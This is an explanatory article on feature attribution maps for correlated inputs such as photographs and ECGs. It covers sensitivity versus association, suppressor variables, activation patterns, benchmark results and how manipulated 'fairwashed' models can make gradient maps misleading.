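# Feature Attribution Maps for Images, Time Series and Other Correlated Inputs

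## Attribution maps and correlated inputs

An attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is an array of scores, one for each position in the input of a machine-learning model. Each score represents that position's contribution to the model's output. The positions are pixels in a photograph and moments in time in a recording. For a photograph, the map usually appears as a layer of colour over the picture. Researchers compute these maps because nobody can tell from the millions of weights in a neural network why it put a picture in a particular class.

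In photographs and recordings, the value at one position predicts the values around it. Such inputs are called correlated, and they complicate attribution. There are several reasonable definitions of how much a position contributes to an output, and some that give identical scores for independent inputs give different scores for correlated ones. People also disagree about how a good map should look. Some expect neighbouring pixels to have similar scores because the pixels themselves are so similar, which would make the map smooth. Others see no reason why a map should be smoother than the model it describes.

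### Models, scores and maps

A model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a single number f(x). A classifier returns many numbers, one per class, so making a map requires picking a class and treating its score as f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the score before the softmax. The softmax is the last step of a classifier and turns the scores into probabilities. The attribution map is a list of d numbers, φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), one for each input.

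VGG-16 is an older, much-studied image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its input is 224 by 224 pixels, so a map of its output has about 50,000 positions. (Each pixel has three colour values, whose scores researchers usually merge into one.) The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus on the ocean floor that VGG-16 wrongly classifies as an eel, giving that class a probability of 70%. The chapter's maps of this picture are for the eel score. A map for any other class could look quite different, even for the same photograph and network.

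The other example is a classifier for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages. The classifier might take ten seconds of an ECG and return a score for an irregular rhythm. At 360 samples per second, the rate in one widely used database, ten seconds gives 3,600 inputs, so the map has 3,600 scores. Schlegel and Keim (2021) reproduce such a map in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby made it for a model that reads the ECG step by step, and drew the trace as a row of dots coloured from blue through green to red according to the score.

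### The basic quantities

The simplest score is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image classifiers in 2014:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

It is the rate at which the output changes when input i alone rises by a tiny amount. Multiplying it by the value of the input gives gradient times input:

xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies the slope for each input by that input's value. For example, the gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, is its list of weights, which is the same for every picture. Gradient times input is wᵢxᵢ, the amount that input i adds to the score of a particular picture.

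"Adds" implies a comparison, in this case with an input of zero. The general name for the point of comparison is the baseline, x′, a reference input (or a distribution of inputs) that stands for a feature's absence. The quantity to explain is then

f(x) − f(x′)

or how far the output has moved from its value at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: all zeros, the average input, random examples from the training data, or a structured reference such as a blurred copy of the picture. None of these is obviously right, and *Saliency Maps* includes a warning that the choice has a large effect on the map. An all-zero image may be black or mid-grey, depending on how the engineer scaled the pixel values.

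A method satisfies completeness if its scores sum to exactly this difference:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

In other words, the scores account for the whole change in output. Gradient times input is complete for a linear model with a baseline of zeros, but often not for a neural network. *Saliency Maps* describes an example from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje in which a single unit takes two inputs, a and b, and returns max(0, 1 − a − b). When both inputs are 0, the unit returns 1. When both are 1, it returns 0, and changing either input slightly doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero for both. Gradient times input is therefore also zero for both, even though together the inputs lowered the output from 1 to 0.

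The Shapley value handles this case better. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players, and in attribution the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all d! orders in which one could add the features, and P is the set of features that come before i in a given order. The Shapley value is thus the average change in the output when feature i arrives. In the example, whichever input arrives first takes the output from 1 to 0, and the later one changes nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives −½, and the scores sum to −1 as completeness requires.

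With thousands of inputs, it is impractical to go through every order, so practical methods sample some of the orders or group the inputs first. A less obvious difficulty is computing v(S), because a network with a fixed number of inputs can't run with some of them missing. The missing inputs are usually replaced either with values drawn without regard to the remaining features or with values that are likely given those features. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two choices agree only when the features are independent.

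### The main families of methods

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, most of which belong to one of four families. Gradient methods start from the derivative and modify it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input, and Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which makes its maps coarse. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT are closely related methods that also pass a quantity backwards through the network, but use their own rules instead of the derivative. Removal methods replace part of the input, for instance with a grey patch, and record how the output changes. SHAP, the best-known application of Shapley values, does this for many combinations of features. Learned-mask methods use an optimiser to find a small region that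 keeps the score high on its own, or whose removal lowers it. Surrogate methods fit a simple model that approximates the network near a single input. LIME, for example, runs the network on altered copies of a picture, fits a linear model to the results and uses the coefficients as scores. The families overlap, and Schlegel and Keim group SHAP with LIME. Methods from different families, and even from the same one, often give conflicting scores for the same prediction.

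### How strongly neighbours are correlated

Whoever reorders the columns of a spreadsheet usually loses nothing, as Schlegel and Keim remark, but pixels and time points have neighbours, and much of the correlation in the data lies between them. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together:

cov(X, Y) = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)]

Here E is the average over the data, and μ_X and μ_Y are the means. The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to lie above their means, or below them, at the same time. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the units. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a signal with a shifted copy of itself. The standard formula, which appears in *ASAP* (2017), a paper on smoothing time series, is

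ACF(τ) = cov(X_t, X_{t+τ}) / σ²

where τ is the lag between two points in time. It presupposes that the mean and the variance σ² stay constant over time. For images the lag becomes a displacement across and down the picture, and Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, make the matching assumption that the correlation between two pixels depends on their displacement and not on where in the picture they lie.

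For photographs, good measurements have existed since the 1990s. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, used about 4,000 calibrated photographs of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels and worked with the logarithm of the light intensity, minus its average. This quantity had a standard deviation of 0.79. The difference between two horizontally adjacent pixels had a standard deviation of only 0.260. Since the variance of a difference between two equally variable quantities is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation, the two figures imply

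ρ = 1 − 0.260² / (2 × 0.79²) ≈ 0.95

The correlation between pixels falls with distance, quickly at first and then slowly. The curve that Huang and Mumford fitted to the squared differences between more distant pixels implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 at 4 pixels and 0.65 at 32. The correlation falls faster vertically than horizontally, which they attribute to the many pictures with bright sky at the top and ground at the bottom. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) reports covariances between pixels in an image dataset that follow the same general pattern but decline about equally in every direction.

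These figures come from large photographs, and a classifier like VGG-16 takes small ones, but the difference in size probably matters little. Huang and Mumford found that over short distances the statistics of photographs hardly depend on scale, so shrinking a picture should leave its neighbouring pixels about as correlated as before.

Successive samples of an electrocardiogram (ECG) are even more strongly correlated. To compress ECGs without loss, Bannajak, Theera-Umpon and Auephanwiriyakul (2023) estimated how well earlier samples predict the next one in *Signal Acquisition-Independent Lossless Electrocardiogram Compression Using Adaptive Linear Prediction*. The best multiplier for predicting a sample from the one before it equals the autocorrelation at lag 1. It averaged 0.99 in each of three databases, although their sampling rates were 250, 360 and 1,000 per second, which put neighbouring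 samples 1 to 4 milliseconds apart. The coefficients for predicting from two earlier samples imply an autocorrelation of about 0.98 at lag 2.

At longer lags, a heart trace differs from a photograph because heartbeats repeat. In *Accurate wavelet thresholding method for ECG signals*, Yu, Feng and colleagues computed the autocorrelation of one clean trace and found a later peak of 0.72 at a shift where the beats line up again. A sample can therefore predict a sample in a different beat better than it predicts many of the samples in between.

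Such regularities exclude nearly all the inputs that a model could in principle receive. A picture with independently random pixels would look like static, and Simoncelli and Olshausen note that people see only a very small fraction of all possible images. They cite an experiment in which Kersten asked people to fill in missing pixels in a picture with four bits per pixel, enough for 16 shades of grey. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that a pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information; the rest was predictable from the surrounding pixels. The data manifold is the small part of input space near which real data lie. Off-manifold inputs are ones that never occur in real data. A model still returns scores for them, but its training data did little to determine those scores.

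### Two pixels and three models

An image of two pixels is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x₁ and x₂ be neighbouring pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.95, the figure for adjacent pixels in photographs. Simoncelli and Olshausen use a two-pixel image of the same kind to illustrate correlation. Plotted against each other, the pairs form a long narrow cloud around the diagonal where x₁ = x₂. Three models take this image as input:

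- Model A returns x₁.
- Model B returns (x₁ + x₂)/2.
- Model C returns x₁ − x₂.

For an ordinary pair such as (1, 0.8), A returns 1, B returns 0.9 and C returns 0.2. For the pair (1, −1), they return 1, 0 and 2. But the data almost never contain such a pair. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1, so its standard deviation is about 0.32, and a gap of 2 between the pixels is more than six standard deviations from the average. The pair (1, −1) is therefore off-manifold, although each of its values is ordinary on its own.

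Model A doesn't use x₂, so someone who wants a map of what the function computes will expect x₁ to get the whole score. But x₂ has a correlation of 0.95 with A's output, so someone who wants to know which parts of the picture carry information about the output could reasonably expect x₁ and x₂ to get nearly equal scores.

In model B the pixels contribute equally, so a map that credits them equally seems right on either view. But A and B return almost the same number for nearly every pair in the data. If their maps differ, the cause is a difference between the models that barely shows in their outputs on real images, and it isn't obvious whether a user should want to see it.

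Model C is a very small edge detector. Its output is near zero where the picture is uniform and large where brightness jumps from one pixel to the next. It uses the difference between the two pixels, which B leaves out because it uses only their sum. Huang and Mumford found that the sum and difference are nearly independent in real photographs, sharing about 0.03 bits of information, compared with 1.80 bits for the two adjacent pixels. Raising x₁ raises C's output and raising x₂ lowers it, so one would expect their scores to have opposite signs. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that neighbouring pixels should receive similar scores.

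## Three questions a map can answer

Asking how much a pixel mattered can mean asking about sensitivity, contribution or association. Sensitivity is how the output would change if that pixel alone changed. Contribution is how much of the output the pixel accounts for compared with a baseline. Association is how strongly the pixel's value is related to the output across many pictures. The answers can differ widely when inputs are correlated, and people who disagree about whether a map is correct are often asking different questions.

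### Sensitivity, contribution and association

For a linear model, the sensitivity to input i is its weight wᵢ, and its contribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Neither formula involves the other inputs. The formula for association does:

cov(xᵢ, f(x)) = w₁ cov(xᵢ, x₁) + … + w_d cov(xᵢ, x_d)

If the inputs are independent, every term is zero except wᵢ var(xᵢ). If each input also has a variance of 1, its association with the output equals its weight, and its contribution relative to the average input is that weight times its difference from the average. An input with zero weight then scores zero on all three.

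When inputs are correlated, the other terms return and each input's association includes a share of its neighbours' weights, which is why association maps tend to be smooth. The two-pixel models from the previous section show how large this effect can be. The baseline in this table is the average picture, in which both pixels are 0.

| Model | Gradient | Contributions for the pair (1, 0.8) | Covariances with the output |
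|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.95) |
| B: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.975, 0.975) |
| C: x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, −0.8) | (0.05, −0.05) |

A and B have clearly different gradients but almost the same covariances, even though A ignores x₂. The covariances for model C, the edge detector, are tiny, partly because its output varies so little. But even after dividing by the standard deviations, the correlations are only about 0.16 and −0.16. It is hard to tell from the brightness of one pixel whether there is an edge, although C depends on both pixels as strongly as A depends on x₁.

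The contributions follow the gradients here because they are calculated on the assumption that removing one pixel doesn't change the other. Methods that replace the removed pixel with a value that is likely given the other pixel would move some of A's credit to x₂.

### An input that only cancels noise

The clearest conflict between sensitivity and association comes from an example in which one input has nothing to do with the target. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, state it for two measurements:

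x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Here s is the signal that the model should recover and d is an unrelated disturbance. The inputs could be two sensors, the second of which picks up only the disturbance. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so a sensitivity map gives both sensors scores of the same size, although x₂ alone contains no information about s.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning an input that has no statistical relation to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. It helps because it becomes informative about the target once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 5, a high value of x₂ means most of the 5 was disturbance and s is small. In causal diagrams, x₁ is called a collider, a variable that two others influence. Fixing the value of a collider makes its causes dependent on each other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses this effect to explain how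 suppressors arise.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version with two classes, in which x₁ is the class label, −1 or 1, plus noise, and x₂ is pure noise that is correlated with the noise in x₁. In one of their settings, the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8. A classifier that used only x₁ would be right about 87% of the time, and the best classifier with both inputs about 97%. The best classifier's weight for x₂ is about −1.01 times its weight for x₁, so anyone who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that the uninformative input mattered slightly more.

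Suppressors are probably common in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better if it is also given the patient's age. In photographs, the background can show how bright the lighting was, which helps a classifier estimate the object's colours.

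### The activation pattern

This problem arises in brain imaging, where neighbouring sensors record overlapping mixtures of the same activity and researchers had been reading the weights of linear models as maps of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) proposed a different map. It gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a cognitive function originates to decide where to remove tissue. The weights describe how to extract the signal from the measurements, but the surgeon needs the reverse, a description of how the signal shows up in each measurement.

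Let ŝ = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d be the model's output. The reverse description is

x = a ŝ + ε

where a is a list of d coefficients, called the activation pattern, and ε is whatever part of the measurements is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves cov(x, ŝ) = a var(ŝ). The left side is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ, times the weights, so

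a = Σw / var(ŝ)

For a single output, the division scales every score by the same factor, so the map is essentially Σw, the list of each input's covariance with the output.

In the two-sensor example, let s and d have variances σ_s² and σ_d². The variance of x₁ is σ_s² + σ_d², the variance of x₂ is σ_d², and their covariance is also σ_d². With weights (1, −1), the two entries of Σw are

(σ_s² + σ_d²) − σ_d² = σ_s²

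σ_d² − σ_d² = 0

The output is s, with variance σ_s², so the activation pattern is (1, 0). Its entries are the coefficients of s in the equations for x₁ and x₂, so the suppressor, x₂, gets zero.

The edge detector C has the same weights, (1, −1), but its activation pattern in the running example is (0.05, −0.05)/0.1 = (0.5, −0.5). When C's output is one unit higher, x₁ is on average half a unit higher and x₂ half a unit lower. The function is identical in the two cases, and a small difference in the data is enough to change the pattern. If d has a variance of 1 and s a variance of 0.108, the two sensors have a correlation of 0.95, just like the two pixels. The only change is that the variance of x₁ is about 11% higher than that of x₂, yet the pattern moves from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0). An association map of a model whose output depends on small differences between neighbours therefore requires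 accurate covariance estimates.

Most other methods give the suppressor, x₂, a nonzero score when the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues derived the formulas for about a dozen methods and found this for the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both common kinds of Shapley value. The usual test of a map's accuracy, which removes an input and measures how much worse the predictions become, also gives x₂ a nonzero score. The methods that give x₂ zero all use the correlations in the training data, but using them isn't sufficient, because one of the two kinds of Shapley value uses them and still gives x₂ a nonzero score.

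Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternNet and PatternAttribution for deep networks in 2018. PatternNet estimates an activation pattern for every neuron and passes the patterns back through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution instead passes back each weight multiplied by the corresponding pattern value. In the two-sensor example, the products are 1 × 1 for x₁ and −1 × 0 for x₂, so the suppressor x₂ again gets zero.

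### Tests on images with known answers

It is hard to tell from a photograph which pixels are suppressors, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made artificial 64-by-64-pixel pictures in which they knew which pixels were relevant. The pictures contain T- or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest of four tasks, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. In the second, the shape is multiplied with the background instead of added to it, and in the third, the shape is moved and rotated at random. In the last task, XOR, every picture contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether one is brighter and the other darker.

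The backgrounds were white noise (in which every pixel is independent), noise blurred with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide, or greyscale photographs. Blurring correlates the noise around a shape with the noise underneath it, so the surrounding pixels can act as suppressors. Each combination of task and background had 40,000 pictures. The researchers trained linear models and two types of neural network, kept those that were right at least 80% of the time, and applied 16 attribution methods. As controls, they used maps that did not depend on the model: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers, and the picture itself with its negative values set to zero.

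They measured how much of each map's total score lay on the shapes, and how far the scores would have to move to turn the map into the correct answer. In most cases the maps did worse on blurred noise than on white noise. When the noise was blurred, a simple Laplace edge detector did better than nearly all the attribution methods on the moving-shape and XOR tasks. No method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the simplest task but badly when the shapes moved, probably because a pattern estimated over many pictures blends the positions together.

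The fall in scores is good evidence that correlated backgrounds attract attribution, but fainter shapes may explain part of it. To keep the tasks solvable, Clark and colleagues mixed the shapes and noise in different proportions. For the moving shapes, the signal made up 0.575 of the mixture on white noise but only 0.375 on blurred noise, where the maps did worse. The accuracies still suggest that the models used the blurred background. On the simplest task, the linear model was right 90% of the time on white noise with a signal weight of 0.03, and 100% of the time on blurred noise with a weaker signal of 0.02.

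If the models were using the background to cancel noise, a sensitivity map should highlight the background. The linear model's gradient measures the model's sensitivity exactly, even if the gradient map scores badly on the benchmark, which tests whether a map finds the pixels that carry information about the class.

In the XOR task, each shape is bright in half the pictures of both classes, so no single pixel is related to the class, and its covariance with the correct answer is zero, like a suppressor's. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as correct because they allow an input to qualify based on how they constructed the pictures. This seems right, but it means that association measured one input at a time can't be the whole standard. *cc-Shapley* makes the same objection, that interactions can create information no variable has by itself.

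### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues tried to extend the activation pattern to such cases. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near one picture, for instance from LIME. It then collects training examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the picture, and calculates the approximation's output ỹ for each of them. The score for an input is

aᵢ = cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ)

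where the covariance and variance use the same weights and λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. The authors use the approximation's output and not the correct label because the label would produce a map of the task, whatever the model had learned.

They demonstrate it with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where the class is the sign of s₁ times s₂. The best classifier uses (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient for x₃ is usually not zero. But the gradients for the three inputs satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0 at every point. The covariance between x₃ and the linear approximation equals that sum times the variance of d, so PatternLocal gives x₃ an attribution of zero.

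That derivation assumes the inputs have the same covariances near the picture as in the whole dataset. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, so the pattern becomes proportional to the gradient again and gives weight to the suppressor. The neighbourhood must be large enough to contain the correlation the method corrects for, which limits how local the map can be.

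On the XAI-TRIS pictures, PatternLocal did better than the other methods on XOR and on moving shapes, except that edge detectors matched or beat it for moving shapes on blurred noise. The comparison somewhat favoured PatternLocal because it had four settings to adjust, while LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. The researchers adjusted each method's settings over 200 trials by comparing its maps with the correct answers, which nobody would have in real use.

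The second test used 7,500 brain scans with three to five artificial lesions each, and a network trained to distinguish compact lesions from irregular ones. For PatternLocal and LIME, the researchers grouped adjacent, similar pixels into superpixels and scored each group as a unit. The table shows results for four of the nine methods, first for complete maps and then for only the scores above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). Distance is how far the scores lie from the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. Lower numbers are better throughout.

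| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside lesions, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside lesions, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

In the table, PatternLocal did not consistently do better than existing methods on the scans, although Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that it did on both benchmarks. With complete maps, it did worse than Integrated Gradients and even the edge detector. Its high scores were the closest to the lesions, but Integrated Gradients had a smaller share of its high scores outside them. That share varied greatly from scan to scan. PatternLocal's advantage over LIME is clearer, since both methods used superpixels.

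### Removing the correlation first

If correlation causes the disagreement, one could remove the correlation before training the model. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the features of a dataset uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. For a linear model on whitened data, weights and covariances agree again. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 attribution methods. They used XAI-TRIS pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, 10,000 for each task. They trained new models on the transformed pictures and used the white-noise pictures as a reference.

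Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation, three closely related transformations, raised the average score across all tasks and methods nearly to the white-noise level. They remove correlations while keeping each new feature similar to an original pixel. The other two transformations, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less. Cholesky whitening works through the pixels in a fixed order, and partial regression replaces each pixel with the part of it that the other pixels do not predict. The improvement varied considerably between attribution methods.

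The theoretical results were almost the opposite. Clark and colleagues showed that, for two inputs, only partial regression reduces the suppressor's weight to zero, while the transformations that worked best on pictures leave it nonzero. In the two-sensor example, partial regression subtracts from x₁ everything that x₂ predicts, which leaves s, so the model no longer needs x₂. But it also subtracts from x₂ what x₁ predicts. If s and d have equal variance, the new x₂ is (d − s)/2, which contains information about the signal.

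Each position in a whitened image is a mixture of the original pixels, so a high score there is not necessarily a score for the original pixel at that position. The model is also different because it was trained on whitened inputs. Whitening may be useful before training a model, but it can't explain a model that already exists.

### Is scoring a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues consider a non-zero score for a suppressor a false positive. They argue that a non-zero score should imply a statistical association between the input and the target, which they call the statistical association property, because people rely on this property when they use maps. A radiologist who sees a patch of healthy tissue highlighted may reject a good model that used the patch to correct for noise elsewhere. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a new risk factor. A patient would gain nothing from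 changing a suppressor, even if the change improved the model's prediction.

The opposing view is that a faithful map should show the suppressor because the model uses it. If the second sensor breaks and reads zero, the model returns s + d instead of s, and an engineer would want to know how much the output depends on that sensor. Haufe and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that most attribution methods aim to find the inputs a model uses. Their own examples include a developer who wants to remove unused inputs. If that developer removed every input with zero association with the target, the two-sensor model would lose its second sensor and return s + d.

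Whether the model "uses" x₂ depends on what one imagines changing. If the disturbance d increases in the world, both sensors rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. In that sense the output doesn't depend on the disturbance, which is the purpose of the subtraction. If somebody edits the recorded value of x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes by the same amount as the edit. People who call the score a false positive and people who defend it are both right, but about different questions. The critics usually have a change in the disturbance in mind, or want to know what the output reveals about the world, while the defenders are thinking of an edit to the record.

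Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, had described a similar choice for Shapley values. They argue that explanations should be true to the model when the model itself is of interest, and true to the data when the model is only a means of studying something else. For the first case, they trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used scores that were true to the model. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model such a score, wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), is the amount by which the output falls when the feature is set to its average μᵢ. The scores would still be useful to an applicant who wants that particular model to predict a lower risk.

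For the second case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Scores that were true to the data recovered more of the 40 genes, because they gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. That would help a biologist choose genes for further experiments. For the loan applicant, it would be a different kind of false positive, because the credit would go to an input that the model ignores, like the 0.95 for x₂ in model A.

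However, a score can be true to the data without having the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues found several scores to be non-zero for a suppressor, including those that Chen and colleagues recommend for the biologist. The recommended scores take into account what an input adds once others are known, and x₂ is informative in that respect.

Some users need more than one of these answers. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. It may be discriminating, or it may be correcting a test score that is biased against one sex, in which case removing the input would make its decisions less fair. A sensitivity map looks alarming in both cases. Checking whether the output is associated with sex helps to distinguish them, though it doesn't settle whether an association is justified. *Feature salience* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for watermarks in photographs.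 A model that identifies a class by its watermark has learned a shortcut that may fail on new pictures, but if watermarks are equally common in every class, the model may only be using them to reduce noise. Training the second model to ignore watermarks could make it less accurate for no benefit, and an attribution map alone can't distinguish it from the first.

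## Many models fit the same correlated data

When inputs are correlated, training data determine a model's output on real inputs much more precisely than they determine its gradient. Networks that make nearly the same predictions can therefore have quite different attribution maps, and each map may be accurate for its own network.

### Two pixels, two gradients

Models A and B from the running example return x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. With a correlation of 0.95 between the pixels, the outputs have a covariance of 0.975 and variances of 1 and 0.975, so the correlation between them is

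0.975 / √(1 × 0.975) ≈ 0.987

But the gradients are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

The two pixels can be replaced by their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and half their difference, (x₁ − x₂)/2. Model A is the sum of these two quantities and model B is the average alone, so the models differ only in the coefficient of the half-difference, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. This coefficient is hard to estimate because the half-difference has a variance of only 0.025, compared with 0.975 for the average. In a linear regression with noisy targets, estimating it as precisely as the coefficient of the average would take 39 times as many examples.

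Where the data barely distinguish between models, the training procedure has more influence on the weights. Weight decay, a common technique, adds a penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂²), to the error. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ and λ is 0.05. The weights that minimise the mean squared error plus the penalty are about (0.74, 0.24), although the correct answer doesn't depend on x₂. Sharing the weight between correlated pixels lowers the penalty and adds little error, since the squared error is only 0.7% of the target's variance. The lasso tends instead to concentrate the weight on one of the correlated inputs, as in the gene example of Chen and colleagues.

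If the pixels were perfectly correlated, x₁ − x₂ would be zero for every picture. Adding c(x₁ − x₂) to a model, for any c, would leave its outputs on the data unchanged but would change its gradient from (w₁, w₂) to (w₁ + c, w₂ − c). The gradients (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99) would then all belong to models that give the same output for every real picture. The data would determine only the sum of the weights, however many pictures there were.

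### Tangent and orthogonal directions

With perfectly correlated pixels, the data manifold is the line x₁ = x₂. A tangent direction is one in which a very small step from a point on the manifold stays on it, here (1, 1). An orthogonal direction is at right angles to every tangent direction, here (1, −1). Any gradient is the sum of a tangent part and an orthogonal part. For model A,

(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

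Model B's gradient is entirely tangent to the line, and the gradient of C, the edge detector, is entirely orthogonal to it. The gradients of A and B have the same tangent part, as they must if the two models' outputs agree everywhere on the line.

The manifold of real photographs is curved, so the tangent directions differ from picture to picture. Brightening a whole object is roughly tangent to the manifold, while brightening one pixel in the middle of it is mostly orthogonal. Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so most directions are orthogonal.

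In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier with bounded derivatives and any target map, there is another classifier that returns the same outputs everywhere on the data manifold and has a gradient map close to the target. If the maps are suitably scaled, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the target is at most k/d, where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of inputs.

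Their simplest example is a bank whose lending model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the model. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and a map of gradient times input highlights the two financial features. Making an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing, and it doesn't always require changing the model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) cites a proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that a dishonest provider can always invent an explanation of a single decision that hides discrimination.

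Anders and colleagues trained image networks to copy the outputs of existing ones while producing maps in the shape of the number 42. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The new maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps under gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Heo and colleagues had earlier trained networks whose maps highlighted the wrong pixels, with little loss of accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues, and Dombrowski and colleagues, changed a network's maps by altering the picture very slightly, without changing the network.

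As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the tangent part of the map, which is the same for all models that agree on the manifold. This requires estimating the tangent directions, either from a picture's nearest neighbours in the dataset or with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. With an autoencoder, the tangent directions are then the ways the reconstruction changes when those numbers change slightly. For CIFAR-10, the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

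### Ocean temperatures with known attributions

A network's map can be arbitrary in this way even if nobody has tampered with the network. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured how much maps vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They took monthly sea-surface temperatures, expressed as departures from normal, on a grid of 18 by 32 cells, of which 460 were ocean. They then used the correlations between these cells to generate artificial temperature grids.

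The researchers strengthened the correlations by repeatedly mixing the correlation matrix with a matrix of ones, which gave nine datasets. By their formula, two cells that are uncorrelated in the real data have a correlation of 0.1 in the first dataset, about 0.94 in the sixth and more than 0.999 in the ninth.

The networks had to predict the sum of 460 piecewise linear functions, one for each cell, so a cell's true contribution is the value of its function. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks on each of four training set sizes (1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million examples), for a total of 360 networks. They made attribution maps for 100 new examples with gradient times input and with SHAP, and calculated how well each map correlated with the true contributions and with the maps from the other networks. They also tried LIME, but left it out because its maps had almost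 no relation to the true contributions.

With 1,000 training examples, the average agreement with the truth did not fall as correlation increased. It rose at first, which Krell and colleagues suspect is because more uniform grids made the function easier to learn. But the spread around the average widened, sharply at the sixth dataset. From there on, more maps were far from the truth than in the less correlated datasets, even though the average was higher. Agreement between the networks varied in much the same way. With a million examples, the maps were nearly perfect at every level of correlation.

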